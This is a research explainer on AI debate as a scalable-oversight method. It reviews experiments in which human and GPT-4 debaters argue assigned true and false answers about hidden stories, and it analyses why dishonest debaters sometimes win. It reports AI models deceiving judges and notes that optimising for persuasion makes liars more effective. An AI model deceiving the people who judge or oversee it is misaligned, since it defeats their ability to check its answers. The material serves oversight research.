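# How dishonest debaters win against honest opponents in AI debate experiments

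## How a debate experiment works and what counts as a dishonest win

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer alone. It belongs to scalable oversight, the search for ways to give reliable feedback to systems whose work people can no longer check directly. Two debaters, usually copies of the same AI model, argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker model, picks one. In most published experiments the judge usually picks the true answer. A dishonest win occurs when the judge picks the false one.

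### The proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game for training AI. Two agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent learns to maximise its own chance of winning. Whether this produces honest agents depends on the hypothesis that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question to be answered separately for each setting.

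"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Each debater attacks the other's last statement, rather than listing the merits of both places, until the debate reaches a statement that the judge can assess unaided. The opponent of a liar can choose any line of attack and needs only one that works.

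A mathematical example shows the asymmetry more clearly. Suppose Alice overstates how many prime numbers there are below 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million). She must also say how many lie in the lower half. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half is false too, and Bob names that half. She splits it again, he names the false quarter, and after twenty halvings they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. In general, *n* halvings settle a count over 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers. Irving and colleagues prove more broadly that, with perfect players, a judge who can make only quick checks reaches the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to extend far beyond what such a judge could solve alone. They offer this as an analogy, not a forecast for real systems. The prime-counting argument also assumes that Bob can always tell which half is false.

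In their own small first test, two programs were given an image of a handwritten digit. One argued for the true label and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that served as judge. Given six random pixels, the classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the six pixels in debate, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The liar's wins clustered on a few digits, with a 5 easily passing for an 8 and a 4 for a 9. This is probably because the rules let players reveal only lit pixels, so the honest player could not show the blank spot that would have ruled out an 8.

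### Why experimenters assign the sides

In the original proposal, both agents may choose the true answer, so neither has to lie. The digit test instead made one player honest and the other a liar, and nearly all the experiments that produced dishonest wins do the same. Irving and colleagues had two reasons for assigning these roles. Human debaters may prefer to tell the truth, so one has to be told to lie. And if the honest player can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, so an agent trained to play perfectly would become honest.

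As a second substitution, they proposed debaters who simply know more than the judge. Debate is meant for AI systems that think better than their judges, but this was hard to arrange in 2018. The proposed setup creates an information asymmetry because the debaters can read a source text and the judge cannot.

### The reading-comprehension experiment

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) turned that idea into a full protocol, with people as both debaters and judges.

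1. The experimenters take a question from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They use hard questions about old science-fiction stories: most annotators who had 45 seconds with the story got them wrong, and every annotator with unlimited time got them right.
2. They keep two of the four options, the one marked correct and the wrong one that annotators most often called the best distractor. Each debater gets one of the two at random.
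3. The debaters read the story, which averages about 28,000 characters. The judge never sees it, and starts by stating a credence in each answer, that is, a probability.
4. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's. A turn has room for 750 characters, of which 250 may be verified quotes, passages that the software has confirmed to appear word for word in the story.
5. The judge comments, asks questions, revises the credences and decides whether to go on. In later rounds the debaters speak one after the other.
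6. When the judge stops, the last credences are the verdict.

The judge's score is log<sub>2</sub>(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the judge's final credence in the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Before the length penalty, a judge who ends at 50% scores −1, one who ends with 99% on the right answer scores almost 0, and one who ends with 99% on the wrong answer scores about −6.6. Judges therefore do better to report doubt honestly, because a confident mistake lowers their score so much. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the judge's final credence in that debater's answer, with no length penalty.

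One debate from the published transcripts shows the procedure working. In the story *Cosmic Yo-Yo*, a young woman named Starre claims an asteroid, and the debaters were asked what gives her the right to it. The honest debater quoted a line in which she explains that, by common law, asteroids up to a certain size belong to whoever is on them. The dishonest debater answered that her grandfather had bought the asteroid for her, but supplied quotes that contained little more than characters' names. The judge's confidence in the common-law answer rose from 50% to 85%, and the judge asked the dishonest debater to respond to the quoted line. The dishonest debater replied that Starre had a motive to lie. When the judge asked for evidence of the motive and the purchase, the debater gave short fragments about the wedding and the grandfather. By the end, the judge was 99% confident in the common-law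 answer, which was correct.

The losing side's quotes in that debate were all genuine. Verification confirms a quote's wording but not its interpretation, so a dishonest debater can use real quotes to support a false story. Verification still matters a great deal. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debates with arguments alone, with quotes alone and with both. A model judge did worst with arguments alone and best with quotes alone, which suggests that free prose mostly helps the debater defending the false answer.

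Khan and colleagues adapted the protocol for AI debaters. Their debates ran for three rounds, and in each round both sides wrote at the same time, using at most 150 words per argument. In the main experiment the debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model of the period. They wrote sixteen drafts of each argument and used the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. Some judges could question the debaters and others only read the finished transcript, but both groups were equally accurate.

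Experimenters hide the story from the judge as a stand-in for the real problem, which is judging questions whose answers no one knows. Verdicts on those questions can't be scored, so experimenters test whether debate can lift a non-expert to an expert's level on questions with known answers, as Julian Michael explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. This test may reward the wrong skill. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, so some of the gain probably comes from fetching evidence rather than from better checking of arguments.

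Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser is randomly assigned the true or the false answer and tries to persuade the judge of it. Consultancy models the worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where one persuasive expert has nobody to contradict it.

### Why dishonest wins equal judge errors

When sides are assigned, one debater defends the answer marked correct and the other defends the answer marked incorrect. The dishonest debater wins exactly when the judge ends up favouring the wrong answer. The rate of dishonest wins is therefore 1 minus the judge's accuracy, so if the judge is right in 84% of debates, the dishonest debater wins 16%.

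The equation does not hold in other designs. Under the 2018 rules, both agents might defend the same false answer, and then the judge is wrong whoever wins. In consultancy, a judge can err by disbelieving an adviser who is right. In a 2023 experiment with GPT-4 as the consultant, Michael and colleagues found that judges were wrong in 26% of sessions where it argued for the correct answer and 13% where it argued for the incorrect one. Elasky and colleagues object to assigned sides partly because forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy look worse than it is. In their own design, one model proposes an answer and a critic agrees or disagrees, so a wrong verdict may mean that the judge accepted a bad answer or rejected a good one.

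The equation also has a drawback, because it combines wins due to skilful lying, poor honest advocacy, inattentive judging and bad questions into a single percentage. Separating these causes requires reading the transcripts, as both research teams did for the debates that judges got wrong. The most common fault they found was that the honest debater used the available evidence poorly.

### How often the dishonest debater wins

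| Experiment | Year | Debaters | Judges | Judge accuracy | Dishonest wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 2023 | People | People | 84% | 16% |
| Michael and colleagues | 2023 | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 22% |
| Khan and colleagues | 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 12% |
| Khan and colleagues | 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 24% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People who saw only the question and the two answers in the 2024 experiment were right 60% of the time, so debate cut errors from 40% to 12%. The model judge in the last row was as capable as the debaters and lacked only the story. When given the story, it was right 92.5% of the time.

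These percentages come from small samples. Michael and colleagues collected 154 debates between people, of which the dishonest debater won about 25, and 87 debates between copies of GPT-4, of which the dishonest debater won about 19. The difference between their 16% and 22% could be due to chance. Khan and colleagues gathered more judgments, but their main test with human judges used only 47 questions.

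In the 2023 human debates, judges were often confident in their wrong verdicts. About 12% of judgments made with at least 95% confidence were wrong, while a well-calibrated judge would be wrong at most 5% of the time. The 2024 judges were better at knowing when they were unsure. In the debates they only read, excluding every verdict below 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and left an error rate of 6%.

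All four rates describe people or models from 2023 and early 2024. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still used the hidden-story set-up in October 2025, but the newest error rates come from a different kind of test. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, with no hidden text. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, so the dishonest debater still won about 42% of the time. Accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% with GPT-5.2 as the judge and fell from about 85% to 79% with Claude Sonnet 4, though a drop that small may be noise.

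That 42% is not directly comparable with the 12% and 16% above, because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, whereas the judges in the 2023 experiment nearly always started undecided, close to 50%. The higher figure still suggests that the earlier rates were low partly because the judges had no opinion to defend and both sides could quote from a text.

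### What "honest" and "correct" mean here

"Honest debater" is an assigned role. The person or model in that role can misread the story, and Michael and colleagues report at least one who lied on purpose. An honest debater can also disbelieve its own side, and may lose votes as a result. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their prior beliefs. That experiment used subjective questions with no answer marked as correct, so the size of the effect in debates over facts is still unknown.

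Dishonest debaters can also argue less well because they don't believe the answer they are defending. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when defending the false answer, probably because their training had rewarded honesty. To reduce this, they used plausible wrong answers and reworked the prompts. They warn that concessions inflate the judge's accuracy, so a debater fully willing to deceive might have won more often than the 2024 figures show.

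"Correct" here means marked correct in the dataset, and the marking is sometimes wrong. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the story, whether the marked answer was right. In about 13% of ratings, the debaters called it disputable or worse. From these ratings, the researchers estimated that even a perfect reader would agree with the marked answer only about 92.5% of the time, so some of the 16% may be cases where the judge chose a defensible answer.

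## The honest debater leaves the decisive evidence unused

In one of the transcripts that Khan and colleagues published in 2024, the honest debater lost even though a few lines of the story settle the question. The judge had to decide what a character named Paul is doing in Tangier. The honest debater argued that he is looking for a source of protein, and the dishonest debater argued that he is scouting locations for thrill-seeking tourists.

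Both answers come from one short conversation between two visitors from other planets. The narrator asks Paul what he is doing on Earth. Paul replies that he is "researching for one of our meat trusts", explains that his people consider humanoid flesh a delicacy, and asks, "How about you?" The narrator answers that he stirs up conflicts for tourists to watch. Paul frowns and complains that this could spoil a lot of good meat.

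In the opening round, each AI debater quoted one of the two job descriptions and attributed it to Paul. After that, the judge only needed to know who speaks which line. In the second round, the honest debater correctly said that the narrator speaks the line about tourists, but offered no proof and repeated the meat-trust quote. The dishonest debater replied that Paul speaks both lines and that the meat research is a side detail. In the third round, the honest debater repeated the quote again, and the dishonest debater falsely claimed that Paul gives the tourist speech in answer to the narrator's question.

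Any of three short quotes would have exposed this. "I asked him" comes just before the meat-trust line, so the line answers the narrator's question. "How about you?" comes just after the line, which shows that somebody else speaks next, but the honest debater's quote always stopped right before those three words. "Paul frowned" follows the tourist speech, so Paul is listening to it.

The judge complained that nobody had shown verified evidence such as "said Paul", and leaned towards the dishonest debater because the software had highlighted the tourist quote as genuine. The honest debater's quote also matched the story word for word. The judge gave the false answer 55%, the lowest confidence the scale allowed for a chosen answer, but the verdict counts as an error in the accuracy figures just as a more confident one would.

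Khan and colleagues say that the word limit ruled out quoting the whole exchange, though they think a well-chosen part would have been enough. But the exchange as they print it is only about 90 words long, so it would have fitted within the 150-word limit with some room left to explain it.

In one debate, the honest side won with a well-chosen quote. The question was about a girl called Teena, and the false answer was that her friend Eddie teaches her about isotopes on a hike. The dishonest debater used a real quote of Eddie explaining isotopes. The honest debater replied that Eddie gives this explanation later, over dinner, and quoted Teena's mother asking him for it. The judge ended 85% confident in the right answer. The mother's request gives little support to the honest debater's own answer, but it shows that the opponent's quote comes from a different scene.

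Judges depend heavily on what the debaters choose to reveal because they see little of the text themselves. In the debates between people that Michael and colleagues ran in 2023, the two sides together revealed 3.5% of the story on average. If the honest debater overlooks a decisive line, the dishonest debater has no reason to reveal it, and the judge can't tell that it exists.

### How often this happened in the AI debates

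Khan and colleagues examined every wrong verdict by their human judges in the final test. They read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories, and labelled each verdict with all the errors that contributed to it. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had chosen quotes poorly. Often the honest debater didn't use a line from the story that would have clearly proved the right answer or disproved one of the opponent's claims. Another common problem was repeating old quotes instead of presenting new evidence.

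The other labels were much less frequent. The honest debater failed to answer the opponent's arguments adequately in 26% of the wrong verdicts. The right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes in 26% as well, including some of the same verdicts. Judges misread the debate or overlooked key evidence in 25%. The right answer required large inferences beyond the text in 14%, and the debate was hard to follow in 9%. A false intuition misled the judge in 5%, the honest debater ignored the judge's questions in 5%, the judge selected the wrong answer by accident in 4%, and the judge made an invalid leap of logic in 2%.

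These figures are less reliable than they appear. They are consistent with a total of about 57 wrong verdicts on only 47 questions. Because several judges ruled on each question, one hard question or one badly argued debate could account for several wrong verdicts.

The honest debater missed the best line even though it had the whole story. The instructions told the debaters to select the best quotes and said that repeating a quote brings no advantage. Part of the explanation may be that the copy of the model that chose among the sixteen drafts of each argument had not read the story. It could compare the quotes in the drafts, but it could not tell when all sixteen had missed a better one.

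Khan and colleagues also tried a method that should have fixed this problem. A critic model that had read the story suggested improvements to a draft, and they told it that its most important task was to point out better quotes. The resulting arguments were more persuasive than unassisted ones but less persuasive than those chosen from many drafts. Models of early 2024 seem to have been worse at finding a missing quote than at recognising a good argument that was already written.

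### The error table for debates between people

Michael and colleagues did a similar analysis a year earlier, with much stronger debaters. Twelve of their nineteen participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The researchers tagged each debate that the judge got wrong with one or more causes. The table lists all their tags for debates. The last column is reconstructed from the percentages, each of which matches a whole number of debates out of 24.

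| Where the fault lay | Tag | Meaning | Share | Debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater | Suboptimal evidence use | Did not present important evidence when the debate called for it | 46% | 11 |
| Honest debater | Lack of clash | Did not respond to the other debater | 21% | 5 |
| Honest debater | Honest debater lies | Said something false, and the lie came out | 8% | 2 |
| Honest debater | Debate is confusing | Even an attentive judge would struggle to follow it | 4% | 1 |
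| Judge | Inattentiveness | Missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% | 9 |
| Judge | Misled by intuition | Had a false intuition that the dishonest debater played to | 29% | 7 |
| Judge | Ended too early | Stopped the debate after one round | 25% | 6 |
| Judge | Misinterpreted question | Misread or misunderstood what the question asked | 17% | 4 |
| Judge | Overweights honest debater style | Decided on the basis of superficial behaviour | 13% | 3 |
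| Judge | Last-minute swing | Changed sides and stopped at once, leaving no time for a reply | 8% | 2 |
| Judge | Bias or pathos | Gave in to rhetoric and style | 8% | 2 |
| Question | Bad question | Rested on a false assumption, or had a plainly wrong marked answer | 13% | 3 |
| Question | Focuses on semantics | Turned on slight differences in meaning | 8% | 2 |
| Question | Correct answer is implicit | Required large inferences or guesses beyond the text | 4% | 1 |

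Another tag, used only for consultancy, covers errors where the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. It accounts for 52% of consultancy errors. In debate, the honest opponent is supposed to supply that evidence, and the top row of the table shows how often they failed to.

The 24 debates carry 58 tags, or about 2.4 each, so a typical loss had more than one cause. Poor use of evidence is the most common tag, but 33 tags describe faults by the judges and only 19 describe faults by the honest debaters. Citing only the 46% figure for poor use of evidence makes the honest debaters look more responsible than the full table does.

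### What 24 lost debates can show

The count is small, at 11 cases out of 24, so the 95% confidence interval for the true share is wide, from roughly 28% to 65%. Judge inattentiveness is only two debates behind, so the order of the top two could easily have been reversed. Better support for the ranking comes from Khan and colleagues, who used different debaters, judges and taggers and also found poor use of evidence at the top, by a wide margin.

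The tagging involved a lot of judgement. Four of the paper's authors did the error analysis, and all four had also debated and judged in the experiment. They reported no figure for how often two readers agreed on a tag. They also knew the honest side had lost. Someone who has the full story, knows the right answer and is looking for the cause of a loss will often find a line that would have worked better.

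A more serious problem is that the tags cover only the losses. To tell whether missed evidence causes defeat, we also need to know how often honest debaters miss important evidence and still win. They won about 130 debates, and the published table doesn't show in how many of those they missed such evidence. If they did so in 60, the rate would be 46%, the same as in the losses, and missing evidence would make no difference to the result. If they did so in only 13, they would have lost 11 of the 24 debates in which they missed evidence (46%) and 13 of the other 130 (10%).

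The table also omits blunders by the dishonest debater, since they tend to produce honest wins. An extreme example comes from one of the transcripts that Michael and colleagues picked at random. The question was about the population of an alien people, and after the opening statements the judge was 75% confident in the right answer. In the second round the dishonest debater made no argument and asked the judge for a vote "because it would make me happy". The judge's confidence in the right answer rose to 99%. That debate counts as a success for the procedure, but it doesn't show what would have happened against an opponent who kept trying.

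Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the high accuracy they report may partly reflect mistakes by dishonest debaters who missed strong strategies or gave up too easily. They add that such mistakes are hard to identify, because the analyst would have to invent a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it. Honest debaters' mistakes are much easier to find, because the analyst can look up missed quotes in the story.

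The study as a whole drew a similar complaint about its size. When habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]*, shared it on the AI Alignment Forum, a commenter called it "a de-facto negative result" presented as a positive one. The commenter pointed out that the study reported a significant difference between only one pair of its four conditions. Debate beat consultancy among human debaters with a *p*-value of 0.04, which means a gap at least as large would turn up about 4% of the time if the two procedures were equally good. The commenter had not checked whether the researchers had corrected for making several comparisons, but was glad that somebody had run the study.

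Julian Michael, the lead author, replied that they had made no such correction because this was the main comparison and they had expected a difference there from the start. He also said that each human debate took about two person-hours, so the dataset was bound to be small. His defence is reasonable, though a *p*-value of 0.04 is weak evidence even for a single planned test. Khan and colleagues have since strengthened the case by finding that debate also beat consultancy with AI debaters and human judges (*p* = 0.001 when judges only read the transcript and *p* = 0.048 when they could ask questions). The criticism applies more strongly to the error table, which is based on 24 debates, compared with 250 sessions for the main comparison.

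In the same discussion, a co-author posting as phone.spinning wrote that many of the errors in debate were easy to solve "with more careful judges". The evidence was that phone.spinning and Julian Michael had judged 36 of the human debates and got every one right. Judges with the average 84% chance of being right would do that about once in 500 tries. The comparison somewhat overstates their achievement, since they were the two best judges and had helped to design the experiment. Still, the honest debaters in those 36 debates presumably overlooked evidence about as often as in other debates, and they still won. Some of the eleven debates in the top row may have been winnable with the evidence already presented.

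The AI debates raise the same doubt. Khan and colleagues conclude from their error analysis that the debaters are what holds accuracy back. But accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98% when the researchers pooled up to six verdicts per question and gave confident judges more weight. If poor quotes had made the misjudged debates impossible for any judge to get right, pooling would not have removed most of the errors. Khan and colleagues leave open whether pooling mainly evens out judges' mistakes or honest debaters' mistakes.

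### Would better debaters remove these errors?

Michael and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from the 46%. They argue that mistakes by the honest debater "should go away with increased skill", while the main problem in consultancy, a dishonest expert who hides the evidence, should get worse. If they are right, debate will become more reliable as AI systems improve.

The researchers illustrate their point with a question they ran with both kinds of debater, although they chose the example themselves. In the story *The Cool War*, a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to two Cuban agents. The true answer is that he wants a scapegoat for his own plans, and the false one is that he wants the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. The dishonest side has an excellent quote, because Pashkov tells the Cubans that he favours "any disturbance close to the United States".

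When people debated the question, this quote helped bring the judge to 70% for the false answer after the opening statements. The honest debater recovered, and in the third round quoted a line in which Pashkov, who has taken an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car. The judge went to 99% for the true answer. When two copies of GPT-4 debated the question, the honest copy kept returning to the same quote as its opponent. It eventually quoted a later report that someone had found the invoice, but never the line in which Pashkov plants it. After seven rounds the judge called the debate circular and stopped at 65%.

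GPT-4 generally left evidence unused. The two sides together could quote up to 500 characters of new text per round, but GPT-4 debaters used about 127, while human debaters used 362. In debates, 35% of the text GPT-4 quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3% for humans.

Michael and colleagues expect dishonest debaters to improve along with honest ones, and say that only further experiments can show how the balance will shift. They make this concession in the body of their paper but not in the abstract.

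The rating system that Khan and colleagues used makes the point precisely. They adapted Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in strength into a probability of winning. Each debater gets one rating for defending correct answers, *E*<sub>C</sub>, and another for defending incorrect ones, *E*<sub>I</sub>. When two copies of the same debater meet, the honest copy wins with probability

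1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(*E*<sub>C</sub> − *E*<sub>I</sub>)/400</sup>).

The judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between the honest and dishonest ratings. A gap of 200 points gives an accuracy of about 76%, and a gap of about 350 gives 88%. If better debaters gain 100 points in both roles, the judge is wrong as often as before. The optimistic conclusion holds only if honest debating improves faster than dishonest debating.

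Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between twenty debaters, built from four language models using different methods of improving arguments, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The higher a debater's overall rating, the greater its advantage when arguing for the correct side. When copies of the same debater then debated each other on new questions, the judge was right more often with the stronger debaters. Stronger debaters also tended to use more verified quotes, which is consistent with the idea that using evidence well is part of debating skill.

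The same experiments confirm that pressure to persuade also produces better liars. When Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive consultants, those defending false answers gained more than those defending true ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. In debate, the opponent seems to stop liars from benefiting. However, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael notes that the AI judge in that experiment accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time, which made the consultants' results look especially bad.

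The result was similar but less clear with human judges. They were between 86% and 92% accurate in all the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, and less accurate when Khan and colleagues substituted two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. But their accuracy was nearly the same with Claude 2.1 as with GPT-3.5, although those models' ratings were further apart than the ratings of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. The ratings came from AI judges, and people seem to find different things persuasive.

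Later in 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael tested this directly in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates about the same kind of hidden story. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, and they found no such improvement for consultants. The gain supports the optimistic conclusion, but it is modest. Two of the trained versions, neither of them the best, beat the model they started from in 76% and 79% of debates. Most of the added skill apparently cancelled out when the trained debater faced a copy of itself.

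All this evidence has the same weakness as the 2024 accuracy figures, because the dishonest debaters were models trained to be honest. That training may also explain why they improved more slowly. Michael and colleagues warn against weakening dishonest debaters in this way, because a very successful form of dishonesty could then first appear in much more capable systems, before honest debaters had learned to counter it. A later finding suggests that the handicap isn't poor writing. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that arguments against a model's own beliefs are less persuasive but rate higher in direct comparisons, particularly for clarity and relevance.

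The improvement also comes mostly from tasks with a hidden text, where a better debater has evidence to find. Julian Michael says in his talk that Google DeepMind's experiments on tasks without a hidden text, using a weaker model as judge, gave no positive results for debate. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped on code and logic problems only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Debate made no difference in the two pairings where critic and judge were about equally good. Carro and colleagues' 42% rate of dishonest wins with a far stronger debater also came from questions with no source text to quote.

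For debates like the one about Paul in Tangier, the optimistic conclusion is probably right. A better honest debater would quote "Paul frowned", and even a more skilful dishonest debater would have no genuine quote to counter it. Equal improvement on both sides therefore favours the truth wherever the text contains a short, decisive line. It helps much less with the 26% of errors in which Khan and colleagues found the right answer hard to demonstrate with quotes. A more skilful dishonest debater would also be more likely to argue for a reading of the story that no single quote contradicts.

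## The honest debater admits a mistake or is caught in a lie

An honest debater can also lose by saying something false about the story. Michael and colleagues published two human debates in which this happened. In the debate on *Jupiter's Joke*, the honest debater misread a detail and admitted the mistake. In the debate on *Stalemate in Space*, the honest debater made something up and kept defending it. Both times the dishonest debater was right about the disputed detail, and the judge then chose the wrong answer.

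| Judge's credence in the false answer | *Jupiter's Joke* | *Stalemate in Space* |
|---|---|---|
| Before any argument | 50% | 50% |
| After the opening statements | 65% | 65% |
| After the second round | 50% | 25% |
| After the third round | 90% (final) | 67% |
| After the fourth round | – | 99% (final) |

### The misplaced emeralds

Michael and colleagues printed five of their human debates, chosen at random, and *Jupiter's Joke* is the only one the judge got wrong. The question was what the story's title means. In the story, a court lets Casey Ritter avoid his sentence by going to Jupiter, where scorpion-like creatures hold the secret of anti-gravity. In the true answer, the joke is that the creatures are less dangerous than people think, so the deal may be a good one for Casey. In the false answer, the creatures are tricking him and plan to steal his emeralds and hold him for ransom.

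The dishonest debater opened by arguing that the creatures love jewels and that their queen, Akroida, is violent. The honest debater quoted a description of the creatures as "not ferocious". The honest debater also said the emeralds weren't Casey's and were "ALREADY ON JUPITER", where a fellow prisoner called Pard had hidden them. The judge noticed that the "not ferocious" line comes long before Casey meets any of the creatures, and called the honest debater's use of it disingenuous. The judge also asked the dishonest debater for evidence of the theft and the ransom.

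The dishonest debater had no direct evidence, which they explained by saying that the text stops too early. Instead, they attacked the claim about the emeralds with a verified quote showing that Pard had hidden them on Mars. Casey was taking them to Jupiter. The honest debater agreed at once, saying "I read this too quickly", and returned to the lack of evidence for a trick. They also showed that the dishonest debater had cut a quote short. Akroida's cry "An earthman?" continues "Like Pard Hoskins?", which suggests that she is angry with Pard and not with humans in general.

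This first admission did not visibly hurt the honest debater, since the judge's credence in the false answer fell from 65% to 50%. But the judge asked the honest debater to "reconcile the lie". In the same message, the judge wrote that the emeralds ended up on Jupiter and Casey went to retrieve them, which is much the same mistake the debater had admitted.

When asked about the lie, the honest debater admitted the mistake again and said it didn't help the other side. The honest debater explained the joke as irony, a mismatch between what Casey expects and what he finds. The dishonest debater claimed the creatures had lured Casey to their palace by pretending to want a deal, but quoted nothing to support this. The judge replied that the honest debater had been caught in "a flat-out lie" for the second time and that this alone justified voting for the false answer.

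The judge didn't say what the other lie was. It may have been the "not ferocious" quote, or the claim that only Pard had made Akroida angry, which the dishonest debater disputed in the last round. Or the judge may have counted the mistake about the emeralds twice because the honest debater admitted it twice.

The admission about the emeralds slightly weakened the honest debater's case. If the emeralds had already been on Jupiter, the creatures could not have been planning to steal them from Casey, so the correction removed one objection to the false answer. But it did not support the false answer, because carrying jewels is not evidence that the creatures planned to steal them. The honest debater also granted that the creatures can be dangerous, which is consistent with the true answer that they are only less dangerous than people think.

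Two other admissions were much more relevant to the question. The honest debater admitted that the story never really discusses a joke, which left the true answer as one possible interpretation. The dishonest debater admitted having no direct evidence of a plan for theft and ransom, which makes up most of the false answer. The judge asked how the creatures were tricking Casey but didn't mention the missing evidence in the final verdict. The judge did say there that neither side had proved anything about a joke, which would have been a good reason to stay near 50%.

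### The invented woman

In *Stalemate in Space*, Evelyn gets close to Perat, an enemy telepath. The correct answer is that Perat trusts her because she has fooled him, and the incorrect answer is that he manipulates her because he has probed her true consciousness.

The honest debater had strong evidence from the start. Its opening statement quoted the story's line that Perat had accepted Evelyn "at her own face value", on the basis of false memories. One of the dishonest debater's own quotes describes Perat's probe passing over "the artificial memories she supplied". The judge wasn't sure that accepting Evelyn meant trusting her, and leaned towards the false answer.

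In the second round, the dishonest debater pointed out that Evelyn shoots her father, Lord Kane, and argued that she would only do this if Perat were controlling her. The honest debater answered with another good quote, from soon after the line about Perat's probe, that it "was not too difficult to elude the probe". They added, almost in passing, that another woman had killed Kane, and promised evidence in the next speech. The judge's credence in the false answer dropped to 25%, but the judge now wanted to know who had killed Kane.

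The honest debater didn't need to lie about a second woman. They could have agreed that Evelyn fired the gun and argued that a spy might do even that to protect her cover, which would be consistent with Perat trusting her. According to Michael and colleagues, who had set no rule against lying, the debater lied on purpose, thinking it was the best strategy.

In the third round, the dishonest debater spoke first and said the killing scene uses no names but begins with only Perat and Evelyn on the balcony. The honest debater then quoted a line in which "the woman" lifts a weapon, and said Evelyn was watching from the balcony. The judge noted that the dishonest debater had still given no evidence about Evelyn's true consciousness and had not answered the quote about eluding the probe, but moved to 67% for the false answer anyway.

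In the last round, the honest debater found a later mention of a woman prisoner and said she was the killer. The judge pointed out that this passage comes after the killing and doesn't put a second woman on the balcony. The judge ended at 99%. By then the argument was mostly about who had been on the balcony. The dishonest debater had the better evidence on that point, and the judge treated it as if it settled whether Perat trusted Evelyn.

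Irving and colleagues described a similar collapse in 2018, but in their example the liar defends the false answer. Two debaters can see a photo of a cat and the judge can't. Alice truthfully says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob has to argue that the animal is a dog, so he says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the surrounding area. Bob needs a new lie to protect each old one, until he reaches a lie that the judge can check. The honest debater in *Stalemate in Space* also had to keep adding claims to protect earlier ones: first a second woman, then a reason for Evelyn to be standing by, and finally a prisoner.

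This kind of defeat seems uncommon. Michael and colleagues gave the tag "honest debater lies" to two of their 24 misjudged debates. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 2% to 26%. The tag covers any false statement that the opponent exposes, so it doesn't separate misreadings from deliberate lies. Khan and colleagues had no such label in their analysis of AI debates. Their closest label, for honest debaters who used unverified quotes, applied to none of the wrong debate verdicts.

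### The rule that a caught liar loses

The original proposal called for strict judging. Irving and colleagues say that Bob should win the holiday debate if Alice switches her answer from Alaska to Hawaii, because Bob's suggestion of Bali was a good enough response to Alaska. They also suggest telling judges to punish misleading statements that the opponent exposes, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. A debater has to refute only one of the opponent's arguments, however many there are.

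Michael and colleagues describe a rule under which the judge automatically votes against a debater caught in a lie. If lies are easier to refute than truths, a perfect debater would never lie under this rule. Irving and colleagues accept that losing for changing your argument is unnatural in human discussion, where people learn from each other, but they had in mind fully trained agents that already use the best arguments available.

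The debaters in the 2023 experiment were skilled, but they sometimes misread the story, and the judge couldn't always tell whether a debater had lied. Michael and colleagues also wanted to see what norms would develop without instructions, so they dropped the automatic loss and asked judges only how likely each answer was to be the one marked correct.

A norm against lying developed anyway. Judges usually turned strongly against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, so the judge of *Jupiter's Joke* was applying roughly the 2018 rule in an experiment that had abandoned it. One exception was a debate on a story called *Rx*, in which the honest debater said that two doctors split their work equally. The opponent called this a lie and quoted a line that contradicts it, but the judge still ended at 60% for the answer marked correct.

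A short calculation shows when an automatic loss makes sense. Suppose that only the dishonest debater is caught saying something false in a share *d* of debates, and only the honest debater in a share *h*. If the judge was undecided before, the probability that the debater just caught is the dishonest one is

*d* / (*d* + *h*).

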